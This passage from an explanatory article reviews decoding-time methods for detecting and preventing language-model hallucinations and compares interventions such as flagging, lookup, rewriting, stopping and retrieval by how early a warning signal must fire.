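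Some of the improvement could again come from shorter text, because the method made certain models write less. Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter text to the removal of invented content. GPT-4o rated LLaVA-1.5's descriptions as slightly more detailed with the method, which supports this explanation, but a comparison at equal length would be more convincing. The method adds moderate overhead. With 50 candidates per token, LLaVA-1.5 took 5.35 seconds per picture instead of 3.64 and used about a fifth more memory.

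A picture gives the program a fixed reference throughout the description. A biography written from memory has no such reference, so the method can't transfer directly to factual text. A source document or a retrieved page could serve as the reference, but the comparison would have to be more exact than CLIP's because, according to Marín, embeddings barely change when a year in the text changes.

*Monitoring Decoding* (2025) applies the same idea to text. A monitor checks the unfinished answer, rejects tokens that seem likely to lead to an error, and has the model sample them again. The rationale is that only a few critical tokens cause the hallucination, so writing and comparing several complete answers, as reranking methods often do, is wasteful. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses an internal signal that spikes at steps prone to error. A small probe estimates this signal for the candidate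 tokens and adjusts their scores to reflect it, which improved factual accuracy "in several settings" across five benchmarks. Both methods depend on recognising a bad token as the model is about to choose it, so neither needs the text to drift first.

An outside checker may recognise errors more reliably than the model's own signals. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) compared ways of deciding when to intervene in a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons about pictures. For steps that misdescribed the picture, three small detectors had F1 scores of 9 to 25 out of 100. Asking a model directly gave a score of 31, and using Claude 3.7, a much stronger model, gave 98. Using such a checker requires running a second, larger model during generation, which could take more computation than producing the original answer.

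### Which actions need lead time

The right action depends on how early the signal fires and whether anyone has already seen the text. Suppose a model is writing that Edda Varnholt won a state prize in 1951.

| Action | When the alarm must come | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the claim as doubtful | Any time | Some of the reader's trust |
| Look the claim up | Any time, though a correction may follow the error | One search |
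| Take back the sentence and rewrite it | Before the reader sees it | One sentence's computing, perhaps a worse sentence |
| Choose a different token | As the model chooses the first wrong one | Perhaps a worse word |
| Stop the text | Before the errors it is meant to prevent | All the true statements that would have followed |
| Fetch evidence for the model to use | Before the model writes the claim | One search |

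Marking and checking suit the alarms that researchers have built so far. At the false-alarm rate in Itkin's study, searching after every alarm might be practical, but stopping after every alarm would not be. A late alarm also shows roughly where to look, because wrong tokens tend to come in runs, as Itkin found. So if the alarm sounds at "1951", the program should check the whole claim about the prize, not only the year.

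Even without advance warning, a system can catch errors before the reader sees them by holding back each sentence until a detector has processed it and the next few words. This delays the text slightly. It doesn't help with errors the detector misses, and Itkin's fastest detector missed about three-quarters of the hallucination onsets.

Stopping generation can help even when the signal gives no advance warning. If the signal fires at the false claim about the prize, it is too late to prevent that claim, but stopping still prevents the later error about the place of death. If the program also deletes the sentence about the prize, the reader sees neither error. It is harder to decide whether enough of the unwritten text would be false to justify losing the rest.

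A system must decide early whether to fetch evidence, because the model has to have the evidence before it writes the claim. But the system can make that decision without a drift signal. Roy and colleagues suggest using a probe of the prompt to trigger retrieval before the answer begins, and a program could also routinely look up every subject. In a long biography, a drift signal would be useful only if it showed which of the coming facts needed a search.

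A warning before the error matters most when output or actions can't be held back or undone. By the time a detector reacts, a voice assistant may have spoken the wrong date, and an agent may have sent an email or deleted a file because of a false claim. An agent can often wait for a check just before it acts. Live speech has fewer such pauses, so it would benefit more from a warning that came several words ahead.
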